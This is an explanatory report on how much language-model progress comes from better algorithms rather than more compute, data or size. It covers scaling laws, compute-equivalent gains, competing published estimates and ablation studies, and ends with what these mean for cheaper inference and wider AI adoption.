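# Algorithmic progress at constant data, compute and model size, and whether cheaper inference will spread generative AI

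## What does it mean for a model to improve with the same data, compute and size?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers by using these probabilities to pick one piece after another. Developers can improve a model by making it bigger, training it on more text or using more computing power. They can also get better performance from the same resources by changing the model's design, the way they train it or the text they train it on. This is usually called algorithmic progress. A method that needs fewer resources for the same performance may make AI cheaper to use, and cheaper AI may reach more people and firms.

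All of this depends on what counts as "the same resources", which turns out to be a slippery matter.

### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

A model's size, N, is the number of its parameters, the adjustable numbers it uses to make predictions. During training, the model predicts the next token in a text, a token being about three quarters of an English word. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more likely. D is the number of tokens the model trains on, and training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training.

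Loss measures how badly a model predicts. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers average this over a long test text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Some developers quote perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2 means a perplexity of about 7.4, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

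Size, data and compute are not independent of one another. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted the arithmetic. Running one token through the model takes about 2N operations, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again, another 4N. That makes 6N per token, and over D tokens:

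C ≈ 6ND

The rule leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text the model is processing, though this was small for the models Kaplan and colleagues studied. It also depends on which parameters N includes. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, the tables that turn tokens into numbers, while later work counted all parameters. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) describes this difference in detail.

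A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from N and D. The best known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this curve to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A/N^a is the added loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the added loss from training it on a limited amount of text. A, B, a and b are fitted constants.

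*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and re-estimated the constants as E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their law, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training compute was about 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula puts its loss at 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08, which comes to 1.97 before rounding the parts. Doubling the number of parameters would shrink the size penalty, the first 0.08, by only about a fifth, and each halving of that penalty would take a model about seven times as large.

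The formula describes past training runs, and no deeper law explains its exact numbers. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula fits the original runs well but becomes less accurate the further it is extrapolated to larger runs.

### What is left to change

For an ordinary model, fixing the model size (N) and the amount of training data (D) also fixes the training compute (C). Everything represented by the formula's constants can still change.

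*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) counts the architecture, the optimiser and the training recipe as parts of the "algorithm". The architecture is the structure of the model's calculations. Before 2017 many language models were LSTMs, which read a text one token at a time and carry forward a running memory. The Transformer, which replaced them, lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. Smaller architectural changes alter how a model represents word order or rescales the numbers that pass between its layers. The optimiser is the rule that turns prediction errors into adjustments of the parameters. The training recipe sets how large those adjustments are, how they shrink during training, and how many passages the model processes before each one.

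They also count the split between parameters and data, which can change at constant compute but not at constant data and size. Gopher, an earlier model, had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues' constants give losses of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. The difference counts as a better method if only compute is held fixed, but if the number of parameters and tokens must also stay fixed, it is just a move along the same curve.

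Mixture-of-experts models also weaken the link between size and compute. They send each token through only some of their parameters, so a very large model can use far fewer than 6N operations per training token. For these models, "the same size" could mean the same total number of parameters or the same number used for each token.

Some engineering improvements fall outside the definition. A program that does the same arithmetic faster on the same chips saves time and electricity but does not change C.

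Developers also keep working on a model after pretraining, the main training run. They train it further on worked examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass some test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, list other additions, such as giving the model a web browser, prompting it to reason step by step, or generating many answers and submitting the best. Pretraining loss does not capture the effects of this work. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage, and Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, starts from the corollary that a model's abilities can rise while the underlying model's loss stays the same. Researchers have to test models on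 tasks to see such gains. They also have to decide whether to count the extra compute, because a model that had another round of training has not, strictly, improved at constant compute.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Changes this different need a common unit, and the one that researchers have settled on is training compute. Davidson and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain of an improvement in four steps:

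1. Train a model in the old way with compute C, using C as efficiently as possible, and measure its performance.
2. Train a model with the same C plus the improvement, and measure that.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old way would need to match the improved model.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the old method would need five times the compute to match the new one, the gain is 5. Effective compute is the actual training compute multiplied by the gain, or the amount the old method would have needed.

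Suppose a new method makes every parameter and every training token count double. Train a model of Chinchilla's dimensions with it, and the formula treats the result as a model with 140 billion parameters and 2.8 trillion tokens. The loss falls from 1.97 to 1.94. To get there by the old method, a developer would have to double both N and D for real, and since compute is 6ND, that means 2 × 2 = 4 times the compute. Actual compute is still 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, the compute-equivalent gain is 4, and effective compute is 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. (Doubling both happens to be very close to the cheapest way of reaching that loss, so the definition's demand for efficient training makes almost no difference here.)

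A drop of 0.03 corresponds to a fourfold gain because even large increases in scale bring only small improvements. A small improvement from any other source is therefore equivalent to a large increase in compute.

A gain measured this way applies to the test that produced it. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make an improvement as useful overall as five times the training compute. More training tends to help with nearly everything, while teaching a model to use a calculator helps with sums. The gain may also vary with scale, so Gundlach and colleagues write it as a function, f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. One number is enough if f is constant, but if f grows with C, the improvement is scale-dependent, and a multiplier means little unless the amount of compute and the older method are stated.

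Researchers usually express the pace of progress as a halving time, the time it takes for the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance to fall by half. A halving time of T months means that the compute needed falls by a factor of 2^(12/T) each year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimate a halving time of about 8 months. That is a factor of 2.83 a year, so after one year the same performance would need 35 per cent of the original compute. Over three years the factor compounds to about 23. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay on a web forum, uses the same conversion to compare rates stated in different forms, with fourfold a year equal to a halving time of 6 months and threefold a year equal to one of about seven and a half.

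Ho and colleagues base their estimate on a model that extends the doubling example over time. They assume that "effective parameters" and "effective data" grow exponentially, and because compute is a product of the two, their growth rates add. If each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

### The same amount of text, or the same text?

"The same data" can mean the same amount of text or the very same text. Two models may each train on 1.4 trillion tokens, one on raw web pages and the other on pages filtered for quality. If the model trained on filtered pages does better, that is progress at constant data in the first sense but a change of data in the second.

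Published figures mix gains from better text with gains from better use of text. Ho and colleagues count tokens, and they acknowledge that their method cannot separate the two. The research organisation Epoch AI, in its overview *AI software progress*, groups algorithms, data quality and training techniques together. Gundlach and colleagues, by contrast, trained all the models in their own experiments on one collection of web pages, C4. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, varied text and method separately by training combinations of model recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025 at matched compute.

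Patel and Han could not compare their models by loss on one fixed text, so they used a set of multiple-choice benchmarks. Loss depends on the text being predicted. E, the unpredictable remainder, is a property of the writing, and a model trained on repetitive contracts could reach a very low loss on more contracts and be useless for anything else. The other constants also change with the text. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) had to refit Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to apply it to C4. Token counts are not quite comparable either, because developers choose how to cut text into tokens, and longer tokens put more text into the same D.

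A developer can get good performance for little compute by training a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. But as Epoch AI notes in its newsletter, the usual accounts leave out the compute used to train the large model. Part of the apparent gain therefore comes from that earlier compute.

### From training cost to wider use

A developer pays to train a model once, but inference, running the finished model to produce answers, costs money every time someone uses it. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that inference takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters in the model, so the compute per token depends on the model's size and not on how much text it was trained on. Inference has used more compute than training once the model has processed more than three times as many tokens for its users as it was trained on.

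Training compute and the compute needed per token of use can move in opposite directions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that about 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for a fixed training budget. Some developers train a small model for longer because it will be cheap to run. Besiroglu and colleagues' constants imply that a model half Chinchilla's size could match its loss after training on about 3.6 trillion tokens. Training would take 30 per cent more compute than Chinchilla's, but each token of use would take half as much. The savings would offset the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use, without any algorithmic progress.

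An efficiency gain in training also does not automatically produce an equal gain in inference. With the method that makes parameters and data twice as effective, a developer could match Chinchilla's performance using half the parameters and half the tokens. Training compute would fall to a quarter, but inference compute per token would fall only to a half. If the same fourfold gain had come entirely from better use of data, the developer could keep all 70 billion parameters and cut the tokens to a quarter, leaving inference compute per token unchanged.

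Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that Chinchilla's smaller size cuts the cost of inference and makes the model easier to use on smaller hardware. For better algorithms to spread AI through lower prices, they first have to make inference cheaper, which they may not do if the gains lie in the data or if developers use them to build stronger models. Cheaper inference then has to lower prices, which also depend on chips, competition and the margins that sellers want. Lower prices per token have to make each task cheaper, although a model that writes more tokens per task can use up the saving. Finally, people and firms have to respond by adopting AI more widely, which depends on their price elasticity (the percentage rise in use that follows a one per cent fall in price) and on whether price was what held them back.

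## How much of past progress came from algorithms, and how much from scale?

Language models improved enormously between 2012 and 2023. Developers found better methods but also used far more compute, and the effects are hard to separate because both grew together. Nobody trained a 2012 design with 2023 levels of compute, so researchers have to estimate how well it would have done.

### The first estimates, from image recognition

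Researchers first tried to measure this with image classifiers, programs that name the object in a photograph. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown re-implemented popular later designs to see how little compute each needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months.

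Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that estimates of how much algorithms contributed depend heavily on the performance target chosen. Algorithms look unimportant if the target is easy, because early models could have reached it with a little more compute, but they seem to explain nearly everything if it is hard, because early models might never have reached it with any amount of compute. The estimated pace of algorithmic progress can vary about tenfold depending on the target.

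Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision* (2022), instead fitted a single statistical model to many classifiers. They estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 9 months. They attributed 25 to 70 per cent of the improvement to algorithms, 30 to 55 per cent to compute and 10 to 30 per cent to data. The split was therefore uncertain even in this well-documented field.

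### Adding time to the scaling law

Ho and colleagues took the same approach to language models. They gathered results for more than 400 models on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. They could find the loss, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data for 231 of these models, dating from 2012 to 2023. The largest used more than a hundred million times as much compute as the smallest.

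They then took Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law and let both of its penalties shrink with time:

L = (A/N^a) × e^(−g(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^b) × e^(−h(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. The constants g and h are the yearly rates at which better methods reduce the penalties for limited model size and limited data. E, the loss that no model can avoid, is missing because the data were too noisy to estimate it.

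To express h as an efficiency gain, we calculate how much extra data would have had the same effect. A year of better methods divides the data penalty by e^h, and multiplying the data by k divides it by k^b, so the two effects are equal when k = e^(h/b). If h is 0.02 and b is 0.04, a year of progress shrinks the penalty by only 2 per cent but has the same effect as using 1.65 times as much data. The same calculation with g and a gives the gain for parameters, and multiplying the two gains gives the growth in effective compute.

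Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula. They tested each by leaving out one model at a time, fitting the formula to the rest and checking how well it predicted the missing one. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months. Pooling the ten best versions gave 7.8 months. Some versions let the exponents a and b change over time, which would mean that new methods help large models more than small ones. These versions predicted the data almost as well, so the data were not enough to determine whether the gains depended on scale.

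They also checked whether the pace of progress had changed. Progress seemed markedly faster after the start of 2017 than before, but splitting the data at other years produced only small differences, and they did not regard this as strong evidence of a speedup.

Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the pooled estimate implies that better methods improved performance as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. This figure is very sensitive to the halving time, and would fall to about 11,000 if the halving time were 8.4 months instead of 7.8. Ho and colleagues found no gain of even 10,000 times in their dataset, and warn against concluding that a tiny model with every modern improvement could match a huge one.

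Epoch AI attributes about a fifth of the total gain from algorithms, on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer. Its central estimate is that the Transformer was equivalent to a 7.2-fold increase in compute, with a range from 3.3 to 45.7. Hoffmann and colleagues' better balance between parameters and data was equivalent to a further two- to fourfold increase for the largest models, which Epoch AI equates to 8 to 16 months of progress.

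### Why the stated interval widened

The first version of Ho and colleagues' paper, from March 2024, gave a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months for the halving time. The published version, from a conference later that year, has the same central estimate of 8 months but a 90 per cent interval of 2 to 22 months. The change of confidence level cannot explain the wider interval, because with the same data and method a 90 per cent interval would be narrower than a 95 per cent one.

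The intervals differ because Ho and colleagues updated their data before calculating the later one, according to a note to Epoch AI's 2026 newsletter on software progress. They also fixed a bug that Parker Whitfill, an economist, had found in their code, but this changed the numbers little. The newsletter gives the wider interval as 1.5 to 64 times a year, which is the same range in other units, but labels it a 95 per cent interval.

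Over the period in which the central estimate gives a 22,000-fold gain, a halving time of 22 months would give a gain of about 35-fold, and a halving time of 2 months would give a 17-digit gain. The range is this wide because compute rose with publication date, which makes the effects of compute and time hard to separate. If every developer in a given year had used the same amount of compute, separating them would be impossible, so the estimate relies on differences in compute between models published at about the same time.

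### Sharing out the credit

Dividing an improvement between scale and algorithms is awkward because the effect of each depends on the other. Suppose an old model has an error of 100. Scaling alone would cut the error to 40, better methods alone to 70, and both together to 28. Scaling then accounts for 60 points of the reduction if it comes first but 42 if it comes second, and better methods account for the other 12 or 30.

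The Shapley method, from cooperative game theory, averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. Here scale gets (60 + 42)/2 = 51 points and methods get (12 + 30)/2 = 21, or 71 and 29 per cent of the total. Ho and colleagues divided the credit among four factors: more parameters, more data, better use of parameters and better use of data. The same averaging applies, but over 24 possible orders.

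They applied it to pairs of models and found that scale accounted for 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement and algorithms for the rest. Algorithms contributed the most, about 41 per cent, between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM, and the least, about 5 per cent, between a 2018 Transformer and GPT-2 in 2019.

Ho and colleagues suggest that algorithms came to matter less, mainly because spending on compute accelerated. But their formula calculates the contribution of algorithms from the date, whatever actually changed, and the first pair of models is four years apart while the second is only about one. For the step from the 2016 LSTM to the 2018 Transformer, when the field adopted its most important new architecture, the formula attributes 79 per cent of the progress to the larger number of parameters. According to *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Anson Ho, the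 paper's first author, does not consider the decline after the Transformer robust.

Another way to divide the credit is to compare growth in compute with growth in efficiency. Actual training compute grew about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023. Combined with the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, this raised effective compute 22-billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute contributed 58 per cent of the rise and algorithms 42 per cent. The share for algorithms is slightly higher than any in the Shapley analysis, partly because this method divides up the growth in effective compute, while the Shapley analysis divides up the improvement in the models' predictions.

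### The balance in recent years

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Developers increased compute by using more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips.

If efficiency improved threefold a year while compute grew fivefold, effective compute grew 5 × 3 = 15 times a year. The logarithm of 5 is 1.61 and the logarithm of 3 is 1.10, so compute accounts for 1.61/2.71, or 59 per cent, of the growth. However, part of the threefold gain comes from better training text. If methods alone improve efficiency 1.57-fold a year, compute accounts for 78 per cent of the growth excluding better text.

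The threefold rate in this comparison comes from models published between 2012 and 2023, while the growth in compute is measured from 2020. The comparison also depends on the threefold rate being about right, which several people have since disputed.

### When developers with better methods also use more compute

In Ho and colleagues' formula, every developer has equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this is hard to believe and can distort the result. Suppose one developer has better methods than its rivals and also trains on more data. Its model does better for both reasons, but in the formula the whole difference counts as an effect of data. This makes the estimated effect of data too large and leaves too little improvement to attribute to algorithmic progress.

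The bias is in the opposite direction if developers with better methods use less data, perhaps because they are already ahead of their competitors and see no need to spend more. Whitfill finds both possibilities plausible and does not know which has the larger effect.

To see how large the problem could be, Whitfill took the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data and simulated results in which efficiency grew by 45 per cent a year. The estimated growth was 16.5 per cent a year when better methods went with more data, at a correlation of 0.5, and 93 per cent when the correlation was minus 0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

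The discrepancy in the exponent b is more alarming. It is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the method fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. Since the rate of progress is h divided by b, an estimate of b that was nine times too low would make progress look nine times too fast. Correcting this would lengthen the halving time from 8 months to six years and shrink the yearly gain from threefold to about 12 per cent.

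Whitfill offers this only as a first pass, and much of the gap may arise simply because Ho and colleagues left out E. Their formula treats the whole loss as something that more data could remove, so any given reduction is a smaller fraction of the total, which lowers b. But it lowers h in the same proportion, so h divided by b barely changes, and Ho and colleagues report that including E made little difference to their halving time. The ninefold figure is therefore weak evidence about the size of the bias. The objection still holds, and it applies to nearly every estimate that compares existing models without running new experiments.

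### Ten times a year, or sixty

In the Epoch AI newsletter, Anson Ho himself calls Whitfill's criticism potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal", but he still arrives at a faster rate than before. His best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50, and he adds that this guess might change from day to day.

The guess is higher partly because it covers post-training, the work on a model after its main training run, which the 2024 study left out. Ho also draws on newer estimates. One that he and others made in 2025 was 6 times a year by its main method and 20 by another. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated 3 times a year, with an interval from 2 to 40. As a simpler check, Ho compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model trained with about the same compute. The newer model does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and from the difference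 he calculates a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

With compute growing fivefold a year, the range of Ho's guess is wide enough to change which factor matters more:

| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Share supplied by compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57 times | 7.9 times | 78% |
| 2 times | 10 times | 70% |
| 3 times | 15 times | 59% |
| 10 times | 50 times | 41% |
| 50 times | 250 times | 29% |

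The highest well-known estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, it draws a line through the models that reached that score with less compute than any before them. Each line gives one rate. The median was 16 times a year, and an average weighted by the author's confidence in each line was close to 60.

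The individual rates ranged from about 2 to about 30,000 times a year. Each line passes through only a handful of models, so one unusual model can change its slope a lot. Epoch AI's newsletter gives an extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well, with around a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, compute requirements would fall 244 million-fold in a year, an implausible figure that arises because Grok 4 had used a lot of compute for what it could do. The MIRI post gives a guess of 20 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

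Catching up is also easier than leading. A developer who follows can train a small model on a leading model's answers, and knows from the start that the target is reachable. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) raises the related question of whether to measure progress by how much more compute 2020 methods would need to match a 2024 model, or by how much less compute 2024 methods would need to match a 2020 model. The two answers differ if new methods help large models more than small ones. Effective compute corresponds to the first measure and catching up to the second.

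Catching up is the more relevant of the two for the price of AI, because most users want a known level of performance for less money. But the MIRI post measures only savings in training compute. It scores reasoning models at their highest effort and leaves out the compute they use while answering. In one of its examples, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed its Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. The newer model was still more expensive to use, because it cost about the same per token and wrote many more tokens.

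### Three similar numbers

Two other estimates are close to Ho and colleagues' threefold rate and seem to support it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithms were improving by about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues arrived at about threefold in a separate study of prices, *The Price of Progress* (2025).

Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the agreement is a coincidence. He thinks Ho and colleagues' figure mostly reflects two one-off changes whose advantage grew as models got larger: the switch to the Transformer, and Hoffmann and colleagues' better balance between parameters and data. Amodei's figure covers how models run on hardware as well as how they are designed. When engineers recover efficiency they lost by connecting more chips, Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts the recovery as algorithmic progress, even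 though it also shows up as growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues' figure is about the cost of running models, and Byrnes attributes it mainly to small models that learn from large ones.

Byrnes's estimate is much lower. He puts the total gain since 2018 at less than tenfold, or roughly 30 per cent a year, excluding the Transformer and counting only changes to the core learning method. He attributes a factor of two or three to mixture-of-experts designs, a combined factor of less than 1.5 to five smaller changes, and perhaps another factor of two to other refinements. He treats better data, longer inputs and faster code separately. He points out that gains from faster code must eventually end, because no program can use more than 100 per cent of a chip.

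Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Training nanochat cost $73 seven years later, about 600 times less. He suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning methods for 5, faster code for 2.5 and better data for 8. He chose these factors so that they would multiply to 600, so the check shows only that his account is possible. On his numbers, learning methods improved by about 26 per cent a year. Including faster code and better data raises the rate to 93 per cent, much closer to the usual estimates.

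Byrnes says he wrote the essay quickly and has never trained a language model, so his specific factors deserve little weight. But his complaint about the three rates is sound, because the cost of training and the price of use can fall at the same speed for different reasons.

### Developers' "secret sauce"

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) divide the credit in more detail in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, a study of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Unlike Ho and colleagues, they were able to account for some developers being better than others. Their regression explains a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by its training compute, release period and developer. They attribute the remaining variation to the individual model.

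The calculation uses odds, the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. Ten times the compute multiplied a model's odds by about 2.2. At equal compute, models released in the last of the three periods had about twice the odds of those released in the first, the same gain as from 7.5 times the compute. The midpoints of those two periods are about 19 months apart, so this shared progress was equivalent to multiplying compute by roughly 3.5 each year, not far from Ho and colleagues' rate.

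The differences between developers were larger. The Chinese company DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as a group of small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. These figures reflect training data and the use of large models as teachers as well as design. Among models from the same company, one at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th, even after allowing for release date.

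That spread makes Whitfill's objection more serious. The regression controls for lasting differences between companies but cannot control for differences among one company's models. If companies give their small models the most help from large ones, low-compute models will tend to be more efficient, and the regression will underestimate the effect of compute and overestimate shared progress.

Mertens and colleagues conclude that 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier comes from compute. They compare the best model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and report that compute rose nearly 5,000-fold between them, while the shared gain in efficiency was only 7.5-fold.

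But Llama 2 70B was not the world's best model at the time, since OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. At Epoch AI's trend of fivefold growth a year, compute would have grown about 13-fold in the 19 months between the releases of Llama 2 and GPT-4.5. With a 7.5-fold gain in shared efficiency, compute's share would then be about 56 per cent. The 80 to 90 per cent figure therefore depends heavily on which models count as the frontier.

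Below the frontier, by contrast, the compute needed among the major developers to reach a modest score of 15 per cent (after a correction for guessing) fell 50-fold over the period. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. Mertens and colleagues attribute these gains about equally to shared progress and company-specific methods, and presume that the gains have helped lower the price of using AI.

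### What Google DeepMind says about its own gains

Developers know how much compute they used and which methods they changed, so their accounts are useful, although outsiders can rarely check them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's research from AI, although AI was automating some components of the work. The technology site Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) that the company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

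A few weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, instead emphasised recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build its successors. In an interview published on 29 November, he described it as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have been describing newer models, or counting AI's help with parts of the work even though it had not yet made the whole process faster. The October explanation does not fully separate scale from algorithms either, since organisational investment can pay for researchers who find better methods.

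## Are the gains still there when only the algorithm changes?

The estimates so far compare models that differ in many ways at once. In an experiment, researchers can instead train two models on the same text, change only the method, and measure how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. Gundlach and colleagues did this for many of the methods that developers adopted between 2012 and 2023. Most of the methods helped only a little. The bulk of the gain came from a new architecture and a better way of dividing compute between model size and data, and both help large models far more than small ones.

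### One change at a time

In an ablation, researchers replace one component of a working system with an older version and measure how much worse the system gets. Gundlach and colleagues started from a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about one 20,000th the size of Chinchilla. They trained each variant on 20 tokens per parameter and tried several learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the parameters. They compared how much compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every variant reached.

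| Older component | Newer component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| GeLU activation function | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Sinusoidal position encoding | Rotary encoding | 1.44 |
| Normalisation after each step | Normalisation before each step | 1.87 |
| LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| SGD optimiser | AdamW | 1.67 |
| Older learning-rate schedules | Cosine decay | Under 1.05 |

The activation function is the non-linear step inside each layer, position encoding gives the model information about word order, and normalisation keeps the numbers passed between layers within a sensible range. None of the changes to these components doubled efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues also found that papers introducing a method tended to report larger gains than later papers that only included it in a comparison.

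Even these modest gains are smaller in combination than they would be if they were independent and could be multiplied together. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer" with four components reverted at once. Multiplying the separate gains gave a prediction that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. For the whole step from an LSTM to the modern Transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9 times. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts no longer suit the engine, so testing parts this way would overstate how much each one contributes.

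The size of this shortfall depends on how it is measured. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to many runs. Individual training runs give 2.7 for the four changes and 5.9 for the whole step, and the 2.7 is much closer to the predicted 3.55. The whole step therefore gives a gain of about six to eight times at this scale, but it is unclear how much of that comes from the Transformer itself and how much from later refinements.

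Gundlach and colleagues then used rough figures from other studies for changes they had not tested: 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The product is 7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6, or about 76, which is too small to explain the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of about 290.

### Why the Transformer's advantage grows

The missing factor might appear only in larger models. To find out, Gundlach and colleagues trained the modern Transformer, the Retro Transformer and an LSTM at a range of sizes. The Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM had about 20 million. All of them trained on C4 with the same tokens, and each architecture had its own learning-rate tuning. For each design, they fitted a curve to the lowest loss it could reach with compute C:

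L = 1.9 + A × C^(−a)

The 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can remove. The exponent a was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. Ten times the compute therefore removes about 14 per cent of an LSTM's loss above 1.9, and about 19 per cent of a modern Transformer's.

This small difference compounds as loss falls. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as efficient at 2.5 above it.

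The reason follows from the two curves. Suppose the old method has constants A and a, and the new one has B and b, with b larger than a. The old method uses compute C, and the new one needs compute C′ to match it:

B × C′^(−b) = A × C^(−a)

Solving for C′ gives

C′ = (B/A)^(1/b) × C^(a/b)

and the compute-equivalent gain is

C/C′ = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. Here the power is 1 − 0.067/0.093 = 0.28, so the gain almost doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold.

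The same gain can also be written as a power of the Transformer's own compute, with an exponent of b/a − 1, or 0.39. When the Transformer's compute rises tenfold, the LSTM's must rise about 24-fold to match it, so the gain rises 2.4-fold. This version gives the gain from the architecture for a Transformer with a given amount of compute. It also fits the two measurements. Going from 3.4 to 2.5 takes a modern Transformer about 27 times the compute, and 27 to the power of 0.39 is 3.6, which takes the gain from 7.9 to about 29.

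Earlier evidence on the exponents is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech by Droppo and Elibol, in which Transformers also scaled better than LSTMs. But a 2022 study of translation by Bansal and colleagues, which they also cite, found little difference in how Transformers and hybrids of the two designs scaled with more data.

### Kaplan's rule and Chinchilla's rule

Developers also learned to divide their compute better between model size and training data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most extra compute into bigger models, so that a tenfold increase in compute would mean 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the basis of the Chinchilla rule, gives 2.8 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as many tokens.

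Kaplan's and Chinchilla's rules lead to similar losses at around 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ FLOP and then diverge. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the difference from Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, without training any models. With 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their budget for 2023, a developer following Kaplan's rule would train a model with about 50 billion parameters on 43 billion tokens and reach a loss of 2.22. Under Chinchilla's rule, the model would have about 6 billion parameters, train on 370 billion tokens and reach a loss of 2.12. Reaching 2.22 under Chinchilla's rule would take only 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, a 3.7-fold gain. At 2 × 10²³ FLOP, their budget for 2025, the gain is nearly tenfold.

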